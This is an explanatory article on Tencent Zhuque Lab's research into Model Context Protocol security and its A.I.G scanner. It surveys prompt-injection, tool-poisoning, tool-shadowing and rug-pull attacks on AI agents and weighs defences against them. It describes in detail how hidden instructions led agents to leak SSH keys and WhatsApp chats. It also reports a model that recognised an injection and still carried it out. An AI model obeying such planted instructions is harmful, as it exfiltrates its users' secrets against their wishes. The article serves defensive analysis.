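# Tencent Zhuque Lab's research on Model Context Protocol and AI agent security

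## Zhuque Lab and the Model Context Protocol

Tencent Zhuque Lab is a security research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Much of its recent work concerns AI agents, which are language models that call tools to do things such as read files or send messages. In 2025 the lab began publishing research on how attackers can turn these agents against their users through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. The lab also develops A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), an open-source scanner that checks AI systems for security weaknesses, including the programs that offer tools through MCP.

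### The lab and its people

Zhuque Lab was founded in 2019 and belongs to Tencent's Security Platform Department, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us* and Tencent's *A.I.G*, the front page of the scanner's code repository. The lab works on the security of language models and agents, the use of AI for security work, and the detection of AI-generated text and images. It says it has helped NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft, and open-source projects such as Linux and Hugging Face fix serious vulnerabilities.

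*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the lab's technical report on the scanner, lists the contributors and their roles. Yong Yang, who heads the Security Platform Department, initiated A.I.G. Xing Zheng heads the lab. Huiyu Wu leads the A.I.G project and is responsible for its research, product planning and technical direction. Huangsheng Cheng, the technical lead, designed the overall architecture and developed the core modules. The repository page lists the same roles but mostly uses nicknames, with the project lead appearing as "Nicky". Other Tencent security teams (Keen Lab, WeChat Security and FIT Security) and academic groups at Peking University and Fudan University also contributed.

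The lab both researches these risks and makes a tool for finding them. The tool is free, but the lab's articles on MCP end with an invitation to try it, and the lab is describing its own product when it makes claims there about the tool's accuracy.

### How MCP works

Suppose a user asks an AI application whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow. The application's language model has no live weather data, but the user has connected the application to a weather MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI applications through MCP, and the MCP client is the part of the application that connects to such servers.

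1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes. Here there might be one tool, "get forecast", with the description "Returns the weather forecast for a city on a given date" and two arguments, city and date.
2. The client puts these descriptions into the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it replies. The user's question is in there as well, together with the earlier conversation and the standing instructions from the application's developer.
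3. The model picks a tool and writes out a call: "get forecast", Oslo, tomorrow's date. At this point the call is only text. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The application turns that text into a real call and sends it to the server. The server runs its code, perhaps by querying a weather service, and sends back a result such as "light rain, 8 degrees".
5. The client adds the result to the model's context, and the model answers that yes, the user should take an umbrella.

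Most of this will be familiar to a programmer who has worked with web services, but the second step is unusual. In ordinary software, a function's description is documentation for people and doesn't affect how the program runs. In MCP, the model uses the description to decide what to do. It takes the description in "as trusted context", as Yang and colleagues put it, so whoever writes the description can steer the model.

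This poses little risk to a user with one weather server, but people usually connect several servers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that applications merge the tools from all configured servers into one list and send the whole list to the model with each query. The model therefore reads the weather server's description alongside those of the user's email and file tools, even when the question has nothing to do with weather. The paper also found that the applications did not verify the model's output between the third and fourth steps and ran whichever tool the model named, with whatever arguments it gave. If two servers offer tools with the same name, the application may call the wrong one.

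An attacker can also exploit the fifth step. Suppose the server downloads web pages instead of reporting the weather, and the user asks for a summary of a page. Someone has hidden a sentence in that page telling the model to do something else, such as look up a private file and send it to a certain address. The server correctly returns the page's text. The model now has the user's request and the hidden instruction in the same context, and it may act on both.

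This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the model, but hides instructions in content the model processes, such as a web page, and the model then follows them. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025) lists it first, includes documents and database entries among the possible carriers, and uses a web-fetching server much like the one above as its example. The idea is older than MCP, and Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and others for it. MCP increases the damage the attack can do, since a model with tools for files and email can do more harm than one that can only write a bad summary.

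### What the lab published, and when

In the spring of 2025 Tencent's engineering account published a long analysis of MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google had just released. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects agents to one another. The English version, Tencent Technical Engineering's *Security Analysis of MCP and A2A Protocols for AI Agents*, has no date, but it discusses an attack that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed on 6 April 2025 and treats A2A as new. It mainly criticizes the original MCP specification for omitting basic controls. For example, the model saw a tool's full description while the user saw a simplified one, and servers did not have to prove where their descriptions came from. A revision of 26 March 2025 added support for OAuth 2.1, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account, but many of the safeguards it described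 remained optional. A2A had stronger security features, including authentication, encryption and explicit user consent, but the protocol did not enforce them either, and developers had to build them in.

It is unconfirmed whether Zhuque Lab wrote this analysis. The English text is a condensed repost that credits only Tencent Technical Engineering and does not mention the lab. The analysis recommends security audits of MCP servers before marketplaces list them, and the lab was offering marketplaces that service within weeks, which is some circumstantial evidence that the lab wrote it. However, the scanning project named in the analysis is "McpScanner", not AI-Infra-Guard. A byline on the Chinese original might settle the question. Until then, it is safer to call the document Tencent's spring 2025 analysis and not to attribute its arguments to the lab.

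A.I.G began as a scanner for AI infrastructure, the servers and frameworks on which people run models. Its change log for March 2025 consists largely of updates to its database of known vulnerabilities. Version 2.0 added a framework for scanning MCP servers. SourceForge (2025), which hosts copies of open-source software, dates the version's files to 28 April. By late May the project page, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *AI Infra Guard*, listed nine MCP risks that the scanner could look for and invited marketplaces to run the tool on each server before listing it.

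On 4 September 2025, the lab presented A.I.G as a platform with three functions in Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025). One tests whether a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass its safety training; another checks infrastructure for known vulnerabilities; and the third audits MCP servers. On 25 September, the lab published the article on the ten most common MCP vulnerabilities, which drew on automated scans of thousands of MCP projects from public marketplaces and Tencent's own business. The English version mistranslates some terms. It expands MCP as "Multi-Channel Programming" and calls one of the vulnerabilities a "Carpet-bombing scam". The description shows that this is the rug pull, in which a server behaves harmlessly until the user trusts it and then turns malicious.

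A.I.G is also listed in the Arsenal of Black Hat Europe 2025, the part of the security conference where developers demonstrate their tools. Selection is a sign that the organisers found the tool worth showing, but it does not measure how many vulnerabilities the tool catches. Tencent's 26 December release, *AI-Infra-Guard v3.5.0*, added the slides to the repository, along with an earlier technical report on the scanner.

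In 2026 the lab turned to agent skills, installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *All Articles* lists a first piece on the subject under 23 January. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) followed in April and describes a scan of ClawHub, a marketplace for skills used with the popular agent OpenClaw. The technical report by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, from June, treats MCP servers and skills as related parts of one problem because both bring outside capabilities and outside text into an agent. Development of the scanner has continued since then, and Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026) is dated 26 August.

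### Malicious servers and insecure servers

The lab's lists mix two situations that call for different responses. In the first, the server's developer is the attacker. The September platform announcement gives the example of a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, who installs a plugin that supposedly looks up stock prices. In the background, the plugin reads the user's files and steals API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to online services. In the second, the developer is honest, but either the developer or the person running the server makes a mistake that an outsider exploits. The article on the ten vulnerabilities mentions ida-pro-mcp, a server that lets an agent operate a program for analysing software. The server does what it promises, but if its owner exposes it to the public internet without a login, anyone can connect to it and tamper with the files on the machine it runs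 on.

The right response to a malicious server is to remove it, since no bug fix will help, whereas a user can keep an insecure server once it has been repaired or configured more safely. A flaw such as a missing login check is an ordinary programming error, and security engineers have decades of practice in finding those. A malicious server's code may have no flaws, because the attack can be a single English sentence in a tool description. Yang and colleagues write that attacks through descriptions have "no analogue in traditional software".

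The nine risks on the May 2025 project page fit this distinction fairly well. The lab did not sort them this way, but its description of each risk usually makes clear who is at fault.

| Risk | The server's author is | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | malicious | The author hides instructions in a tool description |
| Tool shadowing | malicious | One tool's description changes how the model uses another, trusted tool |
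| Rug pull | malicious | The server turns malicious after the user has approved it |
| Data exfiltration | malicious | The server induces the agent to give up secrets, or sends the user's data elsewhere |
| Package name squatting | malicious | The server imitates the name of a trusted one |
| Command execution | honest but careless | An outsider gets the server to run harmful commands |
| Weak authentication | honest but careless | An outsider gets past missing or faulty access checks |
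| Insecure key storage | honest but careless | Secret keys stand in plain text in the code or settings |
| Indirect prompt injection | often honest | A third party hides instructions in content that the server passes on |

Five of the nine entries on the May list thus involve a malicious author, compared with three of the ten vulnerabilities on the September list (tool poisoning, tool shadowing and the rug pull). Part of the difference arises because the September list has separate entries for several kinds of code flaw, such as database and file-access errors, while the May list has a single entry for command execution. Still, most of the common problems on the September list come from ordinary carelessness, which would probably surprise a reader who knows MCP security only from the more spectacular demonstrations.

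Indirect prompt injection fits neither category well. The web-fetching server in the lab's example contains no malicious code and arguably no bug, since its purpose is to return whatever the page contains. Invariant Labs ran into the same difficulty in the experiments described in its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. In the first experiment, an agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a second server, which the attacker controlled and used for the attack. On 9 April the company added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker only had to send a message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contact list. Refusing every server from an unknown author would have protected a user from the first attack but not the second.

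## Malicious servers and the safeguards proposed against them

### Tool poisoning, tool shadowing and rug pulls

The term "tool poisoning", for malicious instructions hidden in a tool description, comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, which demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor. The company's researchers wrote a tool that adds two numbers. They hid instructions in its description that told the model to read the user's MCP settings and private SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to other computers) and pass the contents along in an extra argument called "sidenote". Cursor's agent did so. To keep the user from noticing, the instructions also called for an explanation of the mathematics of addition.

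In tool shadowing, a malicious tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. In the company's test, a malicious server provided an addition tool and a trusted server provided an email tool. The addition tool's description claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack works even if the agent never calls the addition tool.

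In a rug pull, a server turns malicious only after the user has come to trust it. Rug pulls have a precedent in public package indexes, where an author can upload a harmless package and add harmful code later.

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. Poisoning refers to where the instructions are, shadowing to which tool they affect, and a rug pull to when the server becomes malicious. One server can do all three, as in the WhatsApp attack.

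### The WhatsApp attack

Invariant Labs published this attack on 7 April 2025, and Tencent's spring analysis opens with it (giving the date as 6 April). The attacker's server, connected alongside the trusted WhatsApp server, offers a single trivia tool that returns a fact of the day. At the first launch, the tool's description is harmless, and the user approves it. At the second launch, the server replaces it with a description containing instructions to address every WhatsApp message to a given phone number, supposedly a proxy, and include the user's recent chats. The next time the user sends a message, the chat history goes to the attacker.

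The attack needs no flaw in WhatsApp, and encryption doesn't prevent it, because the agent already has permission to read and send the user's messages. Cursor and Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call, but the theft was easy to miss in the confirmation window. The window showed an unfamiliar number instead of a contact's name, and the message appeared to be just "Hi". The stolen chats were far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and the window had no visible scrollbar.

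In the code that Tencent Technical Engineering reproduced, the server leaves an empty file on the user's disk at its first launch. At every later launch, it looks for that file and changes the description if the file is there. The code stays the same between launches, so checking it alone would find no change.

### Why a description can do harm

Spelled out in full, the explanation of the attack in Tencent's analysis has five premises:

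1. The model reads the whole of every tool description.
2. The user sees less than the model does.
3. Text from all connected servers sits in the same context.
4. The model may follow an instruction it finds there.
5. The agent already has permission to act on that instruction.

If all five hold, whoever writes one description can use the user's other tools to attack the user. Some attacks need fewer. The attack through the adding tool works with only one server connected, since Cursor's agent can already read files. Hiding the text makes an attack harder to notice, but a user who could see it might well click through anyway.

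| Premise | Safeguards aimed at it |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole description | Separating descriptions from commands; inspecting text before the model gets it |
| The user sees less | Showing the full description and the full call |
| All servers' text shares one context | Stricter boundaries between servers |
| The model may follow the instruction | Training models to refuse |
| The agent has permission to act | Limiting permissions; inspecting calls before they run |

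Signing descriptions and pinning versions do not undermine any of these premises. They protect the assumption, on which the user's approval relies, that the text comes from its supposed author and has not changed since the user approved it.

Isolating servers from one another would require separating them within the model's context, which is difficult. Tencent's analysis recommends running each server in its own sandbox, but a sandbox separates only programs, so the model still reads the trivia tool's description. Invariant Labs says that sandboxing does not prevent this attack. A developer could give each server a separate model session, but then the agent couldn't easily find a date in an email and put it in the calendar. Such combinations are a large part of why people connect several servers.

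### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Researchers have measured how readily models follow such instructions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,312 test cases, each of which pairs a harmless request with a poisoned tool. They put the poisoned description into the model's context beside the server's real tools, sent the request and recorded which tool the model tried to call. An attack counted as a success only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do the harm, as in the WhatsApp case. (The number of test cases is a little uncertain. The paper's own breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a later paper on defending agents, gives 1,348.)

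The researchers tested 20 model settings, counting some models twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% against Qwen3-14b without reasoning to 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Instructions that only altered an argument, such as the recipient of an email, worked 46.7% of the time, more often than instructions to call an unrelated tool. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases.

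Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8b raised the attack's success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Later benchmarks found a similar pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran the attacks with real tools instead of only recording the calls a model wrote. Instructions hidden in descriptions succeeded 48.85% of the time against GPT-5 and 66.89% against Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 2.62% against the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-4o followed nearly all the poisoned descriptions in *When the Manual Lies* (2026).

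The pattern no longer holds for newer models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 45 attack scenarios, running each model in 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The attack succeeded in 8 of 530 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. The attacks differ from those in MCPTox, so the two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable, but such frequent refusals are a clear change from 2025.

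Training probably matters more than capability in resisting indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, two models with nearly equal scores on a hard science test. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

Shaikh and Montaruli counted 22.9% of runs as successful attacks, but they confirmed that secrets had reached their test server in only 12.1% of those successes, or just under 3% of all runs. In about two thirds of the successes, the only evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's call.

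Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because a malicious server with thousands of users gets thousands of attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, succeeded only 0.5% of the time, but they still elicited 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once. Recognising an attack also doesn't always stop a model from complying. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 would identify a description as a prompt injection and then carry out the instruction anyway.

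Better models also help mainly against attacks that depend on persuasion. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted some of the misleading descriptions better, but two attacks that exploited the protocol itself still worked 94% and 100% of the time.

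### Testing the safeguards

Developers of MCP clients and agent frameworks would have to implement most of the proposed safeguards. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in the code of any of the 12 frameworks, and attacks on nine of them succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time. The rate for Pydantic AI was lower, at 16.6%, partly because it happens to reject tools with duplicate names. The researchers sent five vulnerability reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. The protocol's maintainers don't seem to be taking on this work. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 moves enforcement from the protocol to its users' own systems and developers.

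Showing users the full description is the easiest safeguard to build, and it would expose crude attacks like the adding tool. But users would have to read the description of every tool on every server and recognise a suspicious sentence among technical details. Some attacks also use invisible characters that still reach the model, so the client would have to remove or mark these for the display to be complete. Users who read a description only at installation would also miss any later changes to it.

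Tencent's analysis also proposes separating descriptions from commands, with a special syntax for anything the model should execute. But a description can steer a model without containing a command. Zhang and colleagues made malicious copies of ordinary tools and added a line of praise to their descriptions, such as saying that the tool was the best in the world. Attacks that combined this trick with a second one succeeded between 30% and 43% of the time. A false statement of fact, such as that email has to pass through a proxy, can work too. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions a more radical proposal called TRUSTDESC, which generates descriptions from a tool's code instead of trusting the author's. That would remove the attacker's wording, but it requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server doesn't have to provide.

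A digital signature shows who issued a description and whether anyone has altered it since. This helps against impostors and tampering on the way to the user. It does not stop an author who is malicious from the beginning, and an author who carries out a rug pull can sign the new description too.

Pinning works better against rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and raises an alarm if a later hash differs. This would catch the WhatsApp attack, provided the client hashes the description and not just the program. It would also catch a real campaign from August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered text formatting and summaries, counted each client's calls and, after the third, returned new tool descriptions with instructions to look for passwords and keys. A single GitHub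 account proposed adding the server or related files to other people's projects 23 times in 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the change through GitHub when Fogel reviewed them.

For pinning to work here, the client has to recheck the text during a session, because it changes between calls. Pinning also has to cover the server's prompt templates, through which Fogel's team received the malicious instructions.

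Pinning does not detect a malicious description that never changes. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description contains from the start an instruction for the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase, such as "thank you". The hash always matches, although a careful reader of the description could still notice the instruction.

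Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that does some of that reading by searching descriptions for suspicious patterns. It is a useful filter, but it rejected only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, and it also rejected 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence, a small language model trained to recognise risky tool use. It cut the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed under attack also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. To weigh one against the other, the researchers calculate

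net resilient performance = share of tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate).

On average, this score rose only from 33.70% to 34.88%. For GPT-5 it fell from 52.99% to 46.73%, because the defence blocked few additional attacks but much legitimate work.

Inspecting outgoing calls can also miss secrets. Passwords and keys often have a recognisable format, but Invariant Labs points out that an attacker can tell the model to encode them first. Private chats have no such format. In the WhatsApp case, checking that the recipient is the person the user named would probably work better, but the client would need to know what the user asked for.

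### The weather tool that turns after three calls

Tencent Zhuque Lab's own example of a rug pull is the hardest case for these safeguards. In the lab's September 2025 article, a weather tool works normally for three calls, then reads the system's configuration and sends it out.

If the counter is in the code from the start, the tool's description and code are still the ones the user approved when the tool turns malicious. The signature is valid and every hash matches, so pinning detects nothing. Displaying the full description doesn't help either, since it contains only a harmless sentence about the weather.

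The lab's explanation fits two designs for the harmful tool. In the first, the server returns a malicious instruction along with the forecast, and the model can still refuse it or a filter on tool results can still catch it. In the second, the server's own code reads the files and sends them straight to the attacker. The five premises do not apply to this design because the model never receives a malicious instruction. The server is ordinary malware that uses MCP, and even a model that resisted every poisoned description would offer no protection against it.

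Reading the code before installation is a better defence, since a weather tool doesn't need to count its calls and then open configuration files. Testing the tool with four calls instead of one would also reveal the change, but the next attacker can set the counter to 300 or wait for a particular date. A sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses the server can reach is useless against the trivia tool's description, but it is a sensible protection here because it works no matter when the server becomes malicious.

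All of this concerns a server on the user's own machine. A remote weather server can reach the user's files only through the agent. But its operator can replace the code at any time, and the client has no copy to hash.

### How the lab's definitions changed

Zhuque Lab's definitions of these attacks vary. The May 2025 project page and the September article largely agree, although the English version of the article calls tool shadowing "tool coverage", probably because the Chinese word for "cover" can also mean "override". The list of detection patterns in the June 2026 technical report by Yang and colleagues differs from both.

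| Term | May 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Hidden instructions in descriptions | Malicious instructions in descriptions | Tampering with a tool's results; conditional or stealthy logic |
| Tool shadowing | Hidden instructions that redefine another server's tools | Instructions in a description that override other tools | Redefining another tool; hidden instructions in descriptions |
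| Rug pull | A change of behaviour after approval or several runs | A change of behaviour after approval or several normal operations | Malicious shutdown of a service or withdrawal of its capabilities |

Under the 2026 list, the adding tool for which the term "tool poisoning" was coined would count as tool shadowing. The weather tool would no longer count as a rug pull, and its hidden counter would fit best under tool poisoning. The report is inconsistent, because its main text still describes tool poisoning as an attack made through the tool description.

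The new definition of a rug pull may come from the term's older meaning. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, describes a rug pull as an exit scam, in which the people behind a product win customers' trust and then disappear or stop providing the service. Its MCP example, however, is a trusted server whose maintainer releases a version with a backdoor, which is much closer to the lab's 2025 definition. Anyone comparing the lab's figures for these categories across years therefore needs to check which definitions the scanner used.

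## Insecure servers, over-broad permissions and how to limit the damage

### The September 2025 survey

Seven of the ten vulnerabilities in Zhuque Lab's September 2025 article do not require a malicious author. For the article, the lab scanned thousands of MCP projects and recorded over 4,000 findings. The text does not give the exact number of projects, the number of findings in each class, the share that a person confirmed, or how often the scanner flagged harmless code. The top-ten list is an image, so any published counts for each class would have to be in the article's images. The text also does not make clear whether the "most common" vulnerabilities have the most findings or affect the most projects.

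The total counts individual findings rather than vulnerable servers. Tencent's English summary of the article uses the word "instances", and one server can have many. A server with three secret keys in its code and two unsafe database queries could add five to the total. The "thousands" of projects scanned could mean 2,000, an average of two findings per project, or 8,000, an average of one finding for every two projects.

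Some of the findings are probably false alarms, or flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) analysed over 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the AI-identified vulnerabilities were exploitable. The lab used a different scanner, so that rate doesn't apply to its 4,000 findings, but if it did, only about 160 would be exploitable, which is a good reason to want a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) studied the reliability of such scanners on a large scale.

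### Ordinary software flaws

Three of the lab's vulnerability classes come from the old mistake of using outside text in a command, query or file path without checking it.

In command injection, text from the caller becomes part of a system command. For example, a tool might check whether a website is online by pasting its address into a command line. If the caller adds a second command after the address, both run. In SQL injection, the text becomes part of a database query. In the lab's test case, a tool looks up a person called Xiaobai, and the attacker adds a condition that is always true after the name, so the database returns everyone's records. The lab's example of unrestricted file access is memory-bank-mcp, a server that stores notes for an agent. It loads the file at any path it receives, including paths that lead outside the notes folder to system files.

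Programmers have known the fixes for decades. They pass the input separately from the command or query, so the computer never interprets it as an instruction, and they reject any path that leads outside the permitted folder.

Hard-coded keys and missing authentication are even simpler mistakes. A developer writes a password or API key into the code, and anyone who gets the code can use it. The lab shows a test case containing an API key and database login details. The developer has to cancel an exposed key as well as delete it, because older copies of the code may still contain it. The lab's example of missing authentication is ida-pro-mcp, the software-analysis server exposed without a login.

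VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) also stresses that none of this requires bad intent. The audit flagged nearly 8% of the servers as possibly malicious, but honest developers had also published servers with critical vulnerabilities.

Two of the lab's examples are harder to call flaws because running commands or code is the servers' apparent purpose. mcp-terminal runs system commands, and the lab lists it under command injection. mcp-python-interpreter runs Python code, and the lab lists it under remote code execution because an attacker could ask the agent in conversation to run code that downloads and installs a backdoor. If the scanner counted tools like these, some of the 4,000 findings describe intended features.

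### What changes when a model makes the calls

Indirect prompt injection is the only one of the seven classes that exists because a model reads the text. The web-fetching server in the lab's example comes from the Model Context Protocol project itself.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the hijacking of agents, which it attributes to the protocol's design, from traditional vulnerabilities. Huangsheng Cheng and Huiyu Wu, who lead the lab's work on A.I.G, are among the paper's co-authors. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories and distinguishes new attacks from traditional ones that AI and MCP amplify.

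MCP amplifies these old flaws mainly by giving attackers a new way to reach them. To exploit an unsafe query in an ordinary web application, an attacker has to access the application and enter the malicious input. In MCP, the model writes the input and may copy it from a web page or an email. An attacker's text can therefore reach even a server that runs only on the user's laptop and accepts no outside connections, so skipping input checks is unsafe even when only the developer's own agent calls the server.

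Connecting several servers can complete the chain. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a case in which a web scraper fetched an attacker's page, a second component interpreted part of it as commands, and a command-line tool ran them. The article also reports how the chance of a vulnerable configuration rises with the number of servers:

| Servers connected | Chance of a vulnerable configuration |
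|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | over 71% |
| 10 | nearly 92% |

If each server independently had about a one-in-five chance of introducing a weakness, the figures would be similar, at 36% for two servers (1 − 0.8²) and 89% for ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). They don't by themselves show that combining servers creates risk beyond what each server adds on its own. The scraper case is better evidence for that.

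### Over-broad permissions

A permission is over-broad if it lets a tool or agent do something that its task does not require. For example, a weather tool that can read the user's documents has an over-broad permission. Whether a permission is over-broad depends on the task, so a command-line tool may be right for an agent that maintains servers but far too powerful for one that corrects spelling.

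A code flaw lets someone do what the developer never meant to allow, and the developer can remove it by correcting the code. An over-broad permission can exist even in flawless code, and whoever installs or configures the tool has to narrow it. For example, mcp-terminal exists to run commands, so a patch can't remove that ability without making the tool useless. The lab warns against installing it without user authentication or with excessive privileges. If the agent also reads web pages, any page might contain an instruction that ends up in the terminal.

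Permissions also determine how much damage a code flaw can do. The path error in memory-bank-mcp exposes a few notes if the server can read only its own folder, but much of the computer if the server runs with administrator rights.

The lab's top ten has no separate entry for over-broad permissions and mentions them only briefly, in the entries on command execution and authentication. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate risk and notes that agents with over-powerful tools may go beyond what the user intended, particularly in long-running work.

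Attackers can still misuse the permissions an agent needs after its unnecessary ones are removed. An agent that manages someone's WhatsApp messages has to read and send them, and the WhatsApp attack used exactly those two permissions.

### Testing the limits

In spring 2025, Tencent Technical Engineering recommended fine-grained permissions, user confirmation and sandboxes, and criticised MCP for not requiring authentication. The table applies these three safeguards and mandatory authentication to cases from the lab's list. Its entries are deduced from how each safeguard works, not measured.

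| Case | Narrower permissions | Confirmation | Sandbox around the server | Login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to email a private file | Help if the agent lacks file or email access | Helps if the user reads the call | No help | No help |
| An attacker has the Python server install a backdoor | Little help, since running code is one broad permission | Helps if the user understands the code | Helps a great deal | Stops outsiders only |
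| A false path makes memory-bank-mcp read system files | Help if the server can read only its notes | Helps if the user notices the path | Helps if it contains only the notes | Stops outsiders only |
| A false name makes a database return every record | Help if the tool's account sees few records | Helps if the user notices the name | No help | Stops outsiders only |
| An outsider connects to an exposed ida-pro-mcp | Limit the damage | No help | Limits the damage | Solves it |

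Tencent's version of fine-grained permissions would block arbitrary file reads unless the user explicitly allowed them. That would have stopped the adding tool from getting the user's SSH key, provided the rule also covered the agent's own file tools. The protection also depends on how narrow each permission is. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification on access to servers, uses "files:read" and "files:write" as examples. Permission to read files may be much broader than a task involving one folder requires, and the server's developer decides how finely to divide it.

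The specification's rules for requesting permissions can also give an agent more access than it needs. A client should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server doesn't indicate which ones a request requires, the client should request everything on the server's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When a later operation needs more, the client requests the new permissions together with the earlier ones, so an agent's access tends to grow over a long job.

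In its analysis, Tencent recommends that users confirm any operation that touches files, the network or privileged resources, which covers nearly everything a coding agent does. A user who has approved forty harmless calls may well approve the next one without reading it, though the analysis offers no data on how often this happens. Confirmation also happens in the client, so an outsider who connects directly to an exposed server with other software never triggers it.

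Asking users fewer questions, at better-chosen points, would probably work better. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server answer a call with a question for the user. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Supabase's head of product welcomes this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The server is well placed to recognise such a query, but the method only works if the server is trustworthy.

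A sandbox suits the Python server well. Code running in a closed environment with no network access cannot download a backdoor, and any damage it does stays inside that environment. But the sandbox must give the tool the access it needs, so an interpreter that needs a project folder can still wreck the project. A sandbox also does not protect against injected text. A sandboxed fetch server still returns the attacker's page, and the model may act on it with the email tool, which is outside the sandbox.

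Authentication establishes who is calling a server. It is the right fix for ida-pro-mcp, but it does not stop an injected instruction, because the harmful call then comes from the user's own authenticated agent.

Much of this suggests placing controls in the host, the application that contains the model and the MCP client. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point where software can check a call before it runs, with access to the tool, the intended action and the state of the system. They mapped existing defences and found that most concerned individual tools, with gaps at the host, in network transport and in the supply chain.

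### The comparison with A2A

Tencent considers Google's A2A better equipped than MCP. It says that, besides the features already mentioned, A2A has role-based access control, in which an agent's role determines what it may do. The comparison is a little unfair to MCP because the criticisms concern its first version, from November 2024. A2A came out in April 2025, after MCP had added OAuth 2.1.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes A2A's design similarly, but names OAuth 2.0 where Tencent names 2.1. Agents use A2A to authenticate each other, exchange signed tokens and advertise their abilities in a standard "agent card". These features help to establish who the other agent is and what it may access. An agent with a valid identity could still pass on a malicious instruction, and A2A has no obvious advantage in preventing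 that.

The same researchers identify a more specific gap, which is that MCP does not require clients to verify which provider a tool belongs to. They measured how often calls went to the wrong provider when several servers were connected. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that clients distinguish tools with the same name, for example by adding a server identifier. It also warns that server names may not be unique.

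### What the current MCP specification requires

The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's maintainers plan the next release for 30 March 2027. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations, both in capitals. The rules on access and consent are in its pages on authorization and tools and in the protocol's security guide.

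| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Supporting authorization at all | Optional |
| Accepting only access tokens issued for that server | Required of servers that support authorization |
| Requesting only the permissions an operation needs | Recommended to clients |
| Checking tool inputs and controlling access | Required of servers |
| Letting a person refuse tool calls | Recommended to applications |
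| Showing the full start-up command before a one-click installation | Required of clients that offer one |
| Running local servers in a sandbox | Recommended to clients |

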